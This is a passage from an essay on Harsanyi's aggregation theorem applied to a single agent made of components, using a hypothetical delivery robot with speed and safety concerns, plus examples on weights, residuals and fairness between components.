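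Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap indirectly. They suppose that a welfare scale for each person already exists, and that an old-fashioned utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. Each person's welfare scale puts these outcomes in the same order as the person's expected-utility function, but the two may differ in shape. The crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's utility is then a weighted sum of the people's utilities. It is also an increasing function $f$ of total welfare. If $z_i$ is person $i$'s welfare, and $g_i(z_i)$ is that person's weighted utility expressed in terms of welfare, then, leaving out a constant,

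$$f(z_1+\dots+z_n)=g_1(z_1)+\dots+g_n(z_n).$$

If one unit of welfare moves from the first person to the second, the total stays the same, so $g_2$ must rise by exactly as much as $g_1$ falls, wherever the two people started. This is possible only if the graphs of all the $g_i$ are straight lines with the same slope. This step requires welfare levels to vary continuously, and independently enough across people. Each person's utility is therefore their welfare on another scale, so anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's premises maximises a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal.

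The derivation is sound, but it depends mainly on the assumption about lotteries. Someone who thinks that welfare and attitudes to risk are separate can reply that a utilitarian who adds up welfare will have to violate one of Harsanyi's conditions when risk is involved. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that one may reject the conditions, but they dispute the narrower claim that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism.

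Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, instead doubts that Sen had a determinate welfare scale to appeal to. Ordinary usage settles which of two cubic packages is bigger, but not whether "twice as big" refers to their sides, faces or volume. If "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise with utilities derived from lotteries. Greaves grants that even then the theorem yields only a weighted sum. In 2005, Weymark conceded that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still saw no compelling reason to treat the utilities as more than a representation of an ordering.

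Much of this dispute disappears when the individuals are parts of one agent. Nobody has given grounds for thinking that a robot's speed component has a welfare of its own, so there is no separate welfare scale that its utilities might not match. People also don't suppose that an agent's aims must count equally, so it doesn't matter that the theorem doesn't imply the equal weights of classical utilitarianism.

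Comparisons between components are also less puzzling than comparisons between people. Broome traces the assumption that we can compare people's gains back to completeness, because an observer who ranks every pair of options must rank those that help one person and harm another. Mongin thinks that other premises contribute as well. Such a ranking for a society is an ethical judgement that somebody has to defend, whereas a robot's ranking is a disposition that one can observe.

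Sen's objection comes back, however, wherever a component has another magnitude that can be measured without lotteries, such as the felt urgency of a desire or the bidding power of a shard. The theorem provides no reason to expect the utilities or the weights to track either. A craving that feels overwhelming might have little influence on which gambles the person accepts. Weymark's objection applies to components without change, because an agent whose choices fit a weighted sum may be computing a product.

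### When a component changes

Sen also objected that the weights may depend on the utility functions they multiply, as in the earlier case of the robot retrained to care about scratches.

Mongin proves a version in which the weights stay the same when the components' utility functions change. It concerns a rule that takes any list of these functions and returns a ranking of lotteries for the whole. Suppose that there are at least three outcomes, that the rankings always satisfy the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference, and that the ranking of any two lotteries depends only on the components' expected utilities for those two. Then a single set of weights works for every list, and it is unique up to a common positive factor.

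This rule takes utility functions as input, but many utility functions represent the same preferences. With weights of 2 and 1, the robot prefers B (early, collision) to C (late, no collision) by 2 to 1. If we multiply the safety function by ten, the comparison becomes 2 to 10 and the robot prefers C, although neither component's preferences have changed. Mongin shows that if we require separate rescalings to make no difference, then, given strong Pareto and the same restriction to the two lotteries under comparison, one component becomes a dictator, meaning that whenever it strictly prefers a lottery, so does the whole agent.

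Fixed weights make sense only if the scale of each component's utility function is meaningful. The scales are meaningful in a program that adds up reward signals, because doubling one of the numbers in the code changes what the program optimizes for. If a component is known only through its preferences, they don't determine a scale for its utility function, so its weight can't be fixed.

Peitler and Schlag look for a rule that uses preferences alone and avoids dictatorship. They begin with five conditions:

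- the whole satisfies the expected-utility axioms;
- it satisfies strong Pareto;
- swapping the preferences of two members makes no difference (anonymity);
- preferences about unavailable options make no difference;
- removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the rest.

No rule meets all five. Peitler and Schlag argue that the last two exclude information that obviously matters, and borrow an example from the economist David Pearce. Under one option, four children in a kindergarten each get 1,001 toys and a fifth child dies. Under the other, the four each get 1,000 toys and the fifth is cured. The children's rankings of the two options show only that four prefer the first and one prefers the second. To see that the stakes are unequal, one has to compare both options with other things that could happen to each child, such as dying.

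Peitler and Schlag therefore weaken one of these two conditions at a time. In each case, if there are at least $2n+4$ possible options for $n$ members, exactly one rule remains. It rescales every member's utility function so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the results with equal weights. If they weaken the condition on menus, "worst" and "best" refer to the options currently available. If they weaken the condition on unavailable options, they refer to all possible options. Either way, a member's weight on its original scale changes with the range of its utilities.

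Applied to components, the rule has the strange consequence that adding an outcome can change their weights. On the robot's four original outcomes, both utility functions already run from 0 to 1, and the rule is indifferent between B and C. Adding E, the early delivery in which someone is injured, makes the safety function run from −9 to 1, so rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 divides its old weight by ten.

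| Outcome | Speed | Safety, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: late, collision | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: early, collision | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| C: late, no collision | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: early, no collision | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E: early, injury | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Because injuries are now possible, the rule prefers an early parcel with a minor collision to a late one with no collision. Worse, it treats injuring someone and arriving early as exactly as good as arriving late and hitting nothing. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. These two outcomes, C and E, are each best for one component and worst for the other, and the proof obtains equal weights by showing that the rule must be indifferent between such outcomes. Among people, this indifference follows from impartiality, since nobody's interests should count for more because of who they are. But there is no comparable reason to give a concern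 for punctuality as much influence as a concern for human safety.

Peitler and Schlag apply their rule within one person by treating successive selves as the members, where impartiality is more plausible. Suppose a person has one unit of money to spend over two days, and the value of spending is proportional to the amount. Today's self counts tomorrow's spending at half its value, and tomorrow's self doesn't care what happened today. Each self's best plan has a value of 1, so no rescaling is necessary. When the two selves' values are added, a unit spent today counts 1 and a unit spent tomorrow counts 1.5, because both selves care about tomorrow, so the rule recommends saving everything for tomorrow. Peitler and Schlag note that such results depend on assuming that later selves are indifferent to the past, and they leave open whether that assumption is plausible.

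These rules prescribe how a planner should weigh preferences, but they don't predict an actual robot's weights after retraining, which depend on how the training works.

### Many lists of components for one agent

So far the components have been taken as given. An observer who knows only the whole's preferences also cannot identify the components, because many different lists of components fit those preferences. Each of the following lists meets the theorem's premises for the robot with utilities 0, 2, 1 and 3.

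| First component (A, B, C, D) | Second component (A, B, C, D) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: 0, 1, 0, 1 | Safety: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Reputation: 0, 1, 1, 2 | Speed: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Reputation: 0, 1, 1, 2 | Daring: 0, 1, −1, 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Avoiding the worst: 0, 1, 1, 1 | Remainder: 0, 1, 0, 2 | 1 and 1 |

Reputation is the sum of the speed and safety utilities, and Daring is speed minus safety. The first three lists describe the same two-dimensional set of possible utility functions, so if every component on one list is indifferent between two lotteries, so is every component on the other two. The lists differ over what counts as respecting the components. A robot that cared only about safety would satisfy Pareto preference on the first list, but on the third it would be acting against Daring.

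The last list shows how little is needed. Take any function $g$ on the outcomes, however absurd, and write

$$U=g+(U-g).$$

The robot's utility function is now the sum of two components, $g$ and the remainder. If both components are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the robot. So one could describe the delivery robot as a compromise between a wish to collide with things and a stronger opposing wish.

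The same trick can repair any violation of Pareto indifference. For the hedging robot, we can add a third component whose utility function is the remainder $r$ from the orthogonality proof. If a human mind has preferences that none of its subagents holds, as Hänni suspects, we can likewise assign them to an additional subagent. Determining whether the agent really has the added component requires evidence other than the whole agent's choices, such as the designer's code or experiments on the parts of a network. The fit between an agent's behaviour and a weighted sum of components does not by itself show that the agent has those components.

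### When the theorem excludes nothing

Even a list fixed in advance may be too long for the theorem to have any content, as the robot with three independent components showed. In the simplest such case, each component values exactly one outcome: $u_B$ is 1 at B and 0 elsewhere, and $u_C$ and $u_D$ do the same for C and D. Then, for any utility function $U$ whatsoever,

$$U=U(A)+[U(B)-U(A)]\,u_B+[U(C)-U(A)]\,u_C+[U(D)-U(A)]\,u_D.$$

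The general case is a matter of counting. With $n$ outcomes, the difference between two lotteries is a list of $n$ numbers that add up to zero, so $n-1$ of them can vary freely. Each independent component's indifference imposes one equation on these numbers. If there are $k$ independent components, there remain

$$n-1-k$$

independent ways to alter a lottery without any component minding, and Pareto indifference imposes one equality on the whole's utilities for each. For Speed and Safety this number is $4-1-2=1$, and the one equality is the familiar $U(A)+U(D)=U(B)+U(C)$. With $n-1$ independent components, no equalities are left. Pareto preference still has some force in that case: all three single-outcome components rank A lowest, so the robot may not prefer A to anything.

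The restriction is severe when components are few. Suppose an outcome consists of ten yes-or-no features, and each of ten components has a utility that depends only on a different feature. There are 1,024 outcomes, and Pareto indifference imposes 1,013 equalities. The robot's utilities for the outcome with none of the features and the ten outcomes with exactly one determine its utilities for all the others.

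Counting components isn't enough to show that the theorem has content, however. If outcomes are complete histories of the world, as Hänni takes them to be, they far outnumber any realistic list of components. Yet even one component can make the theorem empty if its utility function copies the whole's. The theorem has content only when someone has described the components, without referring to the whole's preferences, as having utilities that depend on only some of the differences between outcomes. For example, a speed component's utility might depend only on arrival time.

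### Constant rates of exchange

Once the components and their scales are fixed, the theorem does force something substantial: the whole must trade one component's utility against another's at the same rate in every situation. The robot with weights 2 and 1 ranks lotteries by

$$2\times(\text{chance of arriving early})+(\text{chance of no collision}).$$

An extra 10 percentage points on the first chance always makes up for a loss of 20 points on the second, whether the risk of a collision starts at 5 per cent or at 60 per cent, and whether or not late parcels and collisions tend to occur together.

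The rate is constant in units of utility but need not be constant in minutes. If arrival times vary by the minute, the speed component may assign more utility to the first ten minutes saved than to the next ten, and the robot will then accept less risk to save the second ten. But the utility of those minutes can't depend on the safety component's level of utility.

The two shards described earlier, one for eating doughnuts and one for being thin, show what this rules out. Their bidding powers favour eating in the room with the doughnut and abstaining in the room with the mirror. Suppose the agent's preferences match, and neither shard cares which room the agent is in. If the agent tosses one fair coin, it eats in the doughnut room on heads and abstains in the mirror room on tails. If it tosses another, it abstains in the doughnut room on heads and eats in the mirror room on tails. The chance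 of eating is one half with either coin, so both shards are indifferent between them. The agent prefers the first coin because it leads to the action the agent prefers in each room. The agent therefore violates Pareto indifference, and no fixed weights on these two shards can describe its preferences.

One could restore the weighted sum by supposing that the shards do care about the room, so that a doughnut is worth more to the doughnut shard when eaten in the doughnut room. The weights could then stay fixed, because the shards' utilities would account for the changing influence. But this implies that the doughnut shard, considered alone, would prefer the first coin to the second, even though both give it the same chance of a doughnut.

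## Whether the whole must be indifferent when every component is

The hedging robot and the agent with two shards can both be coherent while violating Pareto indifference. So any reason for a single agent to be indifferent whenever all its components are must come from something other than coherence.

For a society, the reason for the condition is moral. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi later called the condition the "individualism postulate". The essay *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* starts from the wish to base one's ethics on what other people need and want, not on one's own goals. On that view, a planner who overrides what everyone prefers puts some private purpose ahead of the people concerned.

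This reason doesn't carry over to the delivery robot, because nobody owes respect to a concern for punctuality. Similarly, a person who treats a compulsive craving as a nuisance doesn't wrong the craving. Pareto indifference even allows the craving to have a negative weight. Pitis chooses it over stronger Pareto conditions partly because it lets a group prefer the opposite of what a sociopath prefers when everyone else is indifferent.

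Inside one agent, then, the condition needs an argument about how the agent works. The obvious one runs as follows.

1. Whatever moves the whole to prefer one lottery to another comes from its components.
2. A component that is indifferent between two lotteries does nothing to move the whole towards either.
3. So if every component is indifferent, nothing moves the whole towards either lottery, and the whole is indifferent too.

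The last step requires completeness, since otherwise the whole might leave the two lotteries unranked. The argument also assumes that the components and the whole use the same probabilities, because agreement based on conflicting beliefs raises separate problems.

Understood this way, Pareto indifference is close to a claim that the list of components is complete. Hänni describes the remainder $r$ in the orthogonality proof as a direction that the collective "would care about" although no individual would. If $r$ isn't zero, the listed components don't fully account for the agent's preferences. A motive may be missing from the list, which would make the first premise false. But the second premise can be false even when no motive is missing.

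### Preferences that no component holds

Suppose a person has a wish to go out and a wish to stay in, and can spend the evening at a party, watching television or reading. The first wish gives the party utility 1 and the other two options 0. The second does the reverse. The person's own utilities are 0 for the party, 0.9 for television and 1 for reading. Each wish gives television and reading the same utility, but the person prefers reading.

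Nascimento analyses an example of this form, which goes back to Weymark, and shows that a weighted sum can approximate the person's utilities closely or fail completely. With the utilities just given, the largest violation of Pareto indifference is 0.1, and a weight of 0.9 on staying in, plus a constant of 0.05, reproduces every utility to within 0.05. If the utility of television drops to 0, so that the person cares only about reading, the violation is as large as the range of the person's utilities. No weighted sum of the two wishes then fits those utilities better than assigning the same number to all three options.

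If Hänni is right that a mind can have preferences of its own, it could prefer one option even when both of its listed components are indifferent. A more careful search for subagents would then not find the third component, perhaps curiosity, that we would naturally assume had been left off the list.

An agent might plausibly have preferences about how a result comes about even when all its components are indifferent. *Other-centered ethics* considers two people, one of whom has made the other a solemn promise. Breaking it would give them utilities of 50 and 10, while keeping it would give them 10 and 20. The same two people then find an object that only one of them can keep. If the first keeps it, the utilities are 49.9 and 10, and if the second does, they are 10.1 and 20. Someone who would let the first person have the object must, by the strong Pareto axiom and transitivity, also approve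 of breaking the promise, because breaking it is slightly better for the first person than getting the object, and keeping it is slightly worse for them than letting the second person have the object. The essay accepts that Pareto removes everything from ethics except individual utilities, and calls the principle appealing for an ethics centred on others. But it expresses more confidence that breaking a promise is wrong, other things equal, than that it tends to have bad consequences for anyone.

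People have similar attitudes towards their own resolutions. Suppose someone has resolved to study tonight and ends up with a free evening. The outcome is just as bad for their ambition, and just as good for their love of leisure, whether they broke the resolution or the library closed. Many people would still mind more if they had broken the resolution. A further component that values keeping resolutions could explain this, but it would be an odd one, since it concerns how the person settles conflicts between the other components.

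The machinery that settles conflicts in an artificial agent might also have such preferences. Suppose the robot has a routine that compares its two components' bids for each route, and close contests take longer and use more battery. Two routes offer the same chances of an early parcel and of a collision, so Speed and Safety are indifferent between them, but one route always leads to a close contest at a junction. If the robot reliably avoids the junction, it might have a preference for avoiding internal delay, or it might only have a rule for breaking ties. To distinguish these, we can make the other route slightly less likely to deliver the parcel early. A robot with only a tie-breaking rule will switch to the junction route, whereas a robot with the preference will give up some punctuality to avoid the contest, and therefore violates Pareto indifference with respect to Speed and Safety.

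### A taste for combinations

Now take a robot that cares about nothing except arrival times and collisions, with these utilities.

| Outcome | Speed | Safety | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: late, collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: early, collision | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C: late, no collision | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: early, no collision | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The robot's utility is $2u_1+u_2+u_1u_2$, where the last term is a bonus of 1 for getting both things right, perhaps because customers leave a tip only for a perfect delivery. Both components are again indifferent between the A–D coin and the B–C coin, but the robot values the first at 2 and the second at 1.5.

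It is hard to say what is missing from the list, because the robot's utility for each outcome depends only on how that outcome suits Speed and Safety, and it rises whenever either of them gains. So the first premise is true in a reasonable sense. The second fails because a component's indifference between two lotteries reflects only its own chances of success, while the robot also cares whether the two successes occur together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that critics of Harsanyi have taken this position for societies, accepting the Pareto principle for sure outcomes but rejecting it for uncertain prospects.

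Many people share the hedging robot's preference for the coin that guarantees one good thing. When someone weighs several attributes of an option, such as salary and holidays, decision analysts use this same pair of coin flips to test whether the values of the attributes can simply be added together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention a similar worry about measuring well-being by trading pleasure against achievement, which assumes that each good contributes independently of the other.

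However, because this robot favours combinations, it, like the hedging robot, turns down some lotteries that both of its components prefer. For example, it turns down the coin toss between B and C when the alternative is a 40 per cent chance of D and a 60 per cent chance of A.

Whether that is a defect depends on whether the components can change the rule that combines them. Hänni points out that if a collective sometimes passes over an option that some members prefer and none disprefers, some members would welcome a change of policy and none would resist it. If the components of a mind could rewrite their rule, one might expect them to remove the preference for combinations. This is the best argument for applying the condition to a single agent, but it doesn't cover a robot whose fixed code gives Speed and Safety no influence over how they are combined.

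The condition also supposes that agreement among the components should settle the matter. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) dispute this for people in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. In their example, two children are about to go blind, and a stranger can give them either of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable impairment, at utility 0.8. The second gives one of them, chosen by chance, perfect sight at utility 1 and leaves the other with a severe impairment at 0.65. Each child's expected utility is higher with the second medicine, at 0.825, so the guardians of both children favour it, but only because neither knows which child will lose. The stranger, who gives extra weight to the worse off, knows that the equal result would be better whichever child turned out to be lucky. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that one should choose what one knows one would choose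 with full information, which here is the first medicine.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument implies nothing about trade-offs within one person's interests, and a separate argument would be needed to show that a whole should be fair to its components. But the difference between what the whole and its components take into account doesn't depend on fairness. Suppose another robot has the same utilities for B and C, and there is a further outcome M, in which the parcel arrives slightly late with a scrape. Each component values M at 0.45, but the robot values it at 2.1 because it dislikes extremes. Both components prefer a coin flip between B and C to M, yet the robot knows that however the coin landed, it would rather have had M. It seems wrong to call the robot's choice of M a mistake because the components agree on the coin flip, since each component's preferences leave out half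 of what the robot cares about.

Another objection is that whether a policy seems better for everyone can depend on how the parties are named. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. Giving it to whoever arrives first yields each of them an expected welfare of 5, and splitting it yields 4, so both seem to do better if the doctor doesn't split it. But the same two people are also Ms Smith, who has already arrived, and Ms Jones, who hasn't, and the doctor doesn't know which of them is Alice. Under those names, the first policy gives Ms Smith 10 and Ms Jones 0, so splitting the dose is better for Ms Jones. The paper holds that one policy should count as better for everyone only if it does so under every suitable set of names, and that any uncertainty, even about a coin toss, is enough to generate new sets.

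One could raise the same objection about the robot, though I don't think it transfers well. The objection would replace Speed and Safety with "the component that the coin favours" and "the component that it doesn't". The flip between B and C gives the first component 1 for certain and the second 0, whereas the flip between A and D gives each an even chance of 1, so neither component is indifferent between the two flips.

 

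Comparing a gain for Speed with a gain for Safety requires a common scale, and components known only through their preferences have none. "The component that the coin favours" also has no ranking of its own, since it refers to Speed or Safety depending on how the coin lands.

### Calculating the residual

The robot with utilities 0, 2, 1 and 4 departs from a weighted sum by an amount that takes three steps to compute.

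First, write the one shift in probability that neither component notices, from B and C to A and D, as the vector $d=(1,-1,-1,1)$. Next, measure how much the robot cares about this shift:

$$U\cdot d=0-2-1+4=1.$$

Finally, divide by $d\cdot d=4$ and multiply by $d$. The residual is

$$r=\tfrac14 d=(0.25,\,-0.25,\,-0.25,\,0.25).$$

Subtracting it from $U$ leaves $-0.25+2.5u_1+1.5u_2$.

| Outcome | Robot | Weighted sum | Residual |
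|---|---|---|---|
| A: late, collision | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: early, collision | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| C: late, no collision | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| D: early, no collision | 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

The weights are averages. An early parcel is worth 2 to the robot if there is a collision and 3 if there isn't, so the weight on speed is 2.5. Avoiding a collision is worth 1 if the parcel is late and 2 if it is early, so its weight is 1.5.

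With more outcomes, many shifts in probability may leave every component indifferent, and finding them by hand is tedious. An ordinary linear regression of the whole's utilities on the components' utilities, with an intercept and every outcome weighted equally, gives the same residual. Pareto indifference holds exactly when the regression fits perfectly.

Nascimento's bound of half the largest violation also holds for Pareto indifference if the weights may have any sign, and no weighted sum can have a smaller maximum error. This robot's largest violation is the 0.5 difference between the two coins, so the smallest possible maximum error is 0.25, which the weighted sum in the table achieves. That is about 6 per cent of the 4-unit range of the robot's utilities. In larger problems, the regression may have a larger maximum error than the best weighted sum because it minimises the sum of squared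 errors instead of the largest error.

### Naming the residual as a component

A defender of Pareto indifference can assign the residual to a third component, as with the hedging robot. But the residual doesn't determine what the new component wants. Each of the following would work, with a constant of −0.5 in the last case.

| Added component | Its utilities for A, B, C, D | Weights on Speed, Safety and the addition |
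|---|---|---|
| Perfection | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1 and 1 |
| Avoiding the worst | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2 and −1 |
| All or nothing | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 |

Under these descriptions, the robot wants perfect deliveries, acts against a wish to avoid disasters, or likes things to go right or wrong together. It makes the same choices among lotteries over the four outcomes in each case.

Adding Perfection also weakens the theorem's conclusion. With four outcomes, the theorem no longer restricts the robot's utilities at all because, as noted earlier, three independent components allow any utility function. Suppose it may also rain, which makes eight outcomes, and that rain affects no component's utility. With only Speed and Safety, the theorem would impose five equalities on the robot's utilities. Adding Perfection leaves four, which together require only that rain make no difference to the robot.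 The theorem then implies only that the robot cares about nothing except arrival times and collisions. It no longer implies that the robot values them additively, which is what made Harsanyi's theorem surprising.

The loss is smaller when outcomes have many features. In the earlier case of ten components that each care about a different yes-or-no feature, adding a component for each of the 45 pairs of features reduces the number of equalities only from 1,013 to 968. So someone who thinks that an agent cares about combinations of two features, but not of three or more, can add these components and still have a theory that observations could refute.

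If the residual is the only evidence for the extra component, with no independent evidence such as a separate bonus for perfect deliveries in the robot's code, Pareto indifference becomes true by definition of every agent with a utility function. Hänni's suspicion that a mind has preferences of its own would then be false by stipulation.

### Components that care about one another

The whole may care about something that its components' utilities don't capture, which leaves a residual. A different problem arises when several components care about the same thing. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* distinguishes a person's own welfare, which it calls personal utility, from what the person tries to maximise, which may include other people's welfare. Two parents consider buying their child an expensive toy. It would add 10 to the child's personal utility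 and take 9 from each parent's. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves, but not about the other parent, so each values the purchase at 10 − 9 = 1. The child is selfish and values it at 10. All three therefore favour buying the toy, although it would lower their total personal utility by 8.

Adding up what the three people try to maximise gives 1 + 1 + 10 = 12, which counts the child's gain three times. Hänni thinks there are reasons to accept the Pareto condition only when members' preferences concern their own welfare. In this example, however, Pareto indifference still holds. A planner who cares about total personal utility can calculate it by adding the parents' utilities and subtracting the child's, which gives 1 + 1 − 10 = −8. The planner's utility is still a weighted sum, but the child's weight is negative, so Pareto preference fails.

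Components can overlap in the same way. Let $p$ be 1 if the parcel is early and $n$ be 1 if there is no collision, and suppose training has left Safety with some concern for punctuality, so that its utility is $n+\tfrac12p$. With weights of 2 on Speed and 1 on Safety, the robot maximises $2.5p+n$. An engineer who wanted $2p+n$ would have to lower the weight on Speed to 1.5. The robot's utility is still a weighted sum of the components' utilities, but the weight on Speed no longer measures how much the robot values punctuality.

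Mutual concern can make Pareto indifference fail only when it makes the components too alike. If each cared about the other's concern as much as its own, both would have the utility $p+n$ and be indifferent between B and C. A robot that maximised $2p+n$ would prefer B, and no weights on these two components could reproduce that preference. The regression gives $1.5(p+n)$ as the closest sum, with residuals of 0.5 at B and −0.5 at C. Pareto indifference can't fail in this way if each component cares more about its own concern than about all the others' together.

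The case of the toy can't arise with only two components either, provided that neither cares more about the other's concern than about its own. The *primer* observes that a change everyone favours can lower the total only if at least two parties lose personally. So Speed and Safety can count one interest twice when they disagree, but they can't both favour a change that lowers $p+n$.

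## Whether the whole may value fairness among its components

Suppose the delivery robot gives Speed and Safety equal weight, and today must either arrive early with a collision (B) or arrive late without one (C). Both options have utility 1. The robot could also toss a fair coin between them, which would give each component an even chance of getting what it favours. The toss also has an expected utility of 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer it to serving one component for certain. With unequal weights, the toss is worse than serving the component with the larger weight. An agent that satisfies independence never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of the options the coin decides between.

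Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used this consequence to object to Harsanyi. A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. If it is equally good for either person to receive it, independence implies that giving it to the first person is exactly as good as tossing a coin. Diamond thought the toss better, because it gives the second person a "fair shake". He therefore denied that a society's preferences should satisfy independence, but did not dispute the Pareto conditions.

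Nobody owes the robot's concern for punctuality fair treatment, so the moral case for the coin toss is weak inside an agent, but there can still be a practical one. *Respecting your local preferences* describes a person, two thirds of whom wants to save the world and one third of whom wants to play video games. The larger part proposes to spend all the time on saving the world, but this arrangement doesn't last. If components can undermine an arrangement, the whole may have to offer each of them something.

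### Fair chances and fair results

Fairness can concern the components' prospects before the coin lands (*ex ante*) or what they have afterwards (*ex post*). Mongin and Pivato (2018) use this distinction to organise the debate about Harsanyi. Tossing a coin between B and C is fair ex ante, since both components have an even chance, but not ex post, since one of them always ends up with nothing. Tossing a coin between A (late, collision) and D (early, no collision) gives them the same chances and treats them alike however the coin lands. Three robots value these options differently.

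| Robot | B for certain | B–C coin | A–D coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding: average of the two expected utilities | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Fair chances: lower of the two expected utilities | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Fair results: expected utility of whichever component is worse off | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Only the fair-chances robot shares Diamond's preference for the B–C coin over B. The fair-chances rule violates independence, while the fair-results rule violates Pareto indifference, as the proof of the theorem showed.

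In his 1975 reply to Diamond, Harsanyi advised anyone who found the weighted sum too insensitive to inequality to reject the Pareto condition and keep the axioms of rational choice. But that leads to the fair-results robot, which values the B–C coin no more than B. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) show in *Fairness and risk attitudes* that no rule can agree with Diamond if it first values each outcome without regard to its probability and then combines those values.

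A common way to save independence, which Bradley and Stefánsson associate with John Broome, is to include the procedure in the description of each outcome. "Early, collision, after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "early, collision, with no toss", and the robot may value it more. But the robot's components, Speed and Safety, don't care about procedures, so each is indifferent between the two outcomes. If the robot isn't, it violates Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem also requires the robot to rank a lottery that gives "early, collision, after a fair toss" with certainty, which is strange because a toss that was certain to favour Speed wouldn't be fair.

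Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which people value chances as well as outcomes. Suppose Speed and Safety each valued an even chance of success at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The B–C coin would then be worth 1.2 in total and B only 1, so even a robot that simply added its components' values would want to toss the coin. Here the components themselves depart from expected utility. Ordinary risk aversion has the opposite effect, since a component that dislikes risk values an even chance at less than half. The theory may suit a patient waiting for a kidney, who can be glad to have had a chance, but it is hard to see why a component that registers only arrival times would value a chance of arriving early for its own sake.

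### Why one toss is enough

Someone who wants fair chances and standard components therefore has to replace independence for the whole with something weaker. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep strong Pareto and continuity and add two conditions. If the whole is indifferent between two lotteries about which its components disagree, it must strictly prefer an even toss between them to either one. If it is indifferent between any two lotteries, it must also be indifferent between a toss that favours one of them and a toss that favours the other at the same odds.

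These conditions hold exactly when some quadratic function of the components' expected utilities represents the whole's preferences, provided that the function rises with each component's utility and ranks mixtures of equally good points above the points themselves. An example for the robot, with $x$ and $y$ as the expected utilities of Speed and Safety, is

$$W=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+2xy.$$

B and C each score 0.5, and the coin toss between them scores 0.75. A toss weighted two to one towards either scores about 0.72. If we raise the coefficients of the two squares from ½ to 1, the formula becomes $(x+y)^2$, which ranks lotteries as the plain sum does, and the preference for tossing disappears.

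But suppose the robot tosses the coin and it selects B. B is worth 0.5 and a toss is worth 0.75, so the robot should apparently toss again, and keep tossing forever. Epstein and Segal answer that the robot must take into account what the first toss might have led to. Before the first toss, a plan to accept the result gives each component an even chance. A plan to toss once more if the coin selects B gives Speed a chance of only one quarter and Safety three quarters, which scores 0.69 rather than 0.75. A robot that keeps to its original ranking of whole plans therefore accepts the result.

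Their numerical example shows what happens when the whole forgets. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. A person values one unit of money at 2 and both units at 3. The whole maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7.

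Once the coin has landed, this plan gives the winner 12 and the loser 2, with a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would leave the winner with 10 and the loser with 3, with a product of 30, so a whole that applied its rule again after the toss would break its own plan. If both people foresaw this, each would expect only 6.5, instead of the 7 they would expect under the plan. The whole can keep to the plan by adding to each person's result what they would have received if the coin had landed the other way, and then multiplying. The plan then scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196, and breaking it scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180. A whole that maximised the sum would not need this adjustment, because 12 + 2 exceeds 10 + 3 both before and after the toss.

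Harsanyi also asked why an artificial lottery should be fairer than the natural one that has already taken place through accidents of birth and life history. Epstein and Segal reply that their condition calls for a toss only when the whole is indifferent between the options, and the whole may not be indifferent if the parties have already had their chance in the natural lottery. If organ transplants were free and safe, a utilitarian would be indifferent between leaving an organ failure with the person it struck and drawing lots to pass it to somebody else. On Epstein and Segal's account, society would leave it with the person it struck.

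The difficulty with this reply is that the model doesn't specify when the record of past chances begins, so someone has to choose. A robot that counts yesterday's green lights as good luck for Speed may favour Safety today, while an otherwise identical robot whose record began this morning tosses a coin. Both have the same components and present options, so an observer who knew only those couldn't predict what either would do.

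### Dividing a cake

Some researchers who treat agents as coalitions of smaller agents object to weighted sums on more practical grounds. Suppose Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to how much cake they get, and they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights differ, whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cake, so someone could get it to give Alice everything by offering one extra crumb on that condition. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for priority, but the merged agent could not strictly prefer the toss, and the loser would have a reason to back out.

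Defenders of the weighted sum reply that people with truly linear utility wouldn't mind these extremes. Suppose that each day the available money buys either ten cakes for one of two such people or twelve for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to serve. Splitting the money gives each person 5.5 cakes on average. If all of it goes to whoever is cheaper, each gets twelve cakes half the time, or 6 on average, so both should welcome an agent that maximises the plain sum.

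The all-or-nothing results come from the linear utilities, not from adding utilities. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the amount of cake they get, equal weights divide ten cakes evenly, and doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and the other person two.

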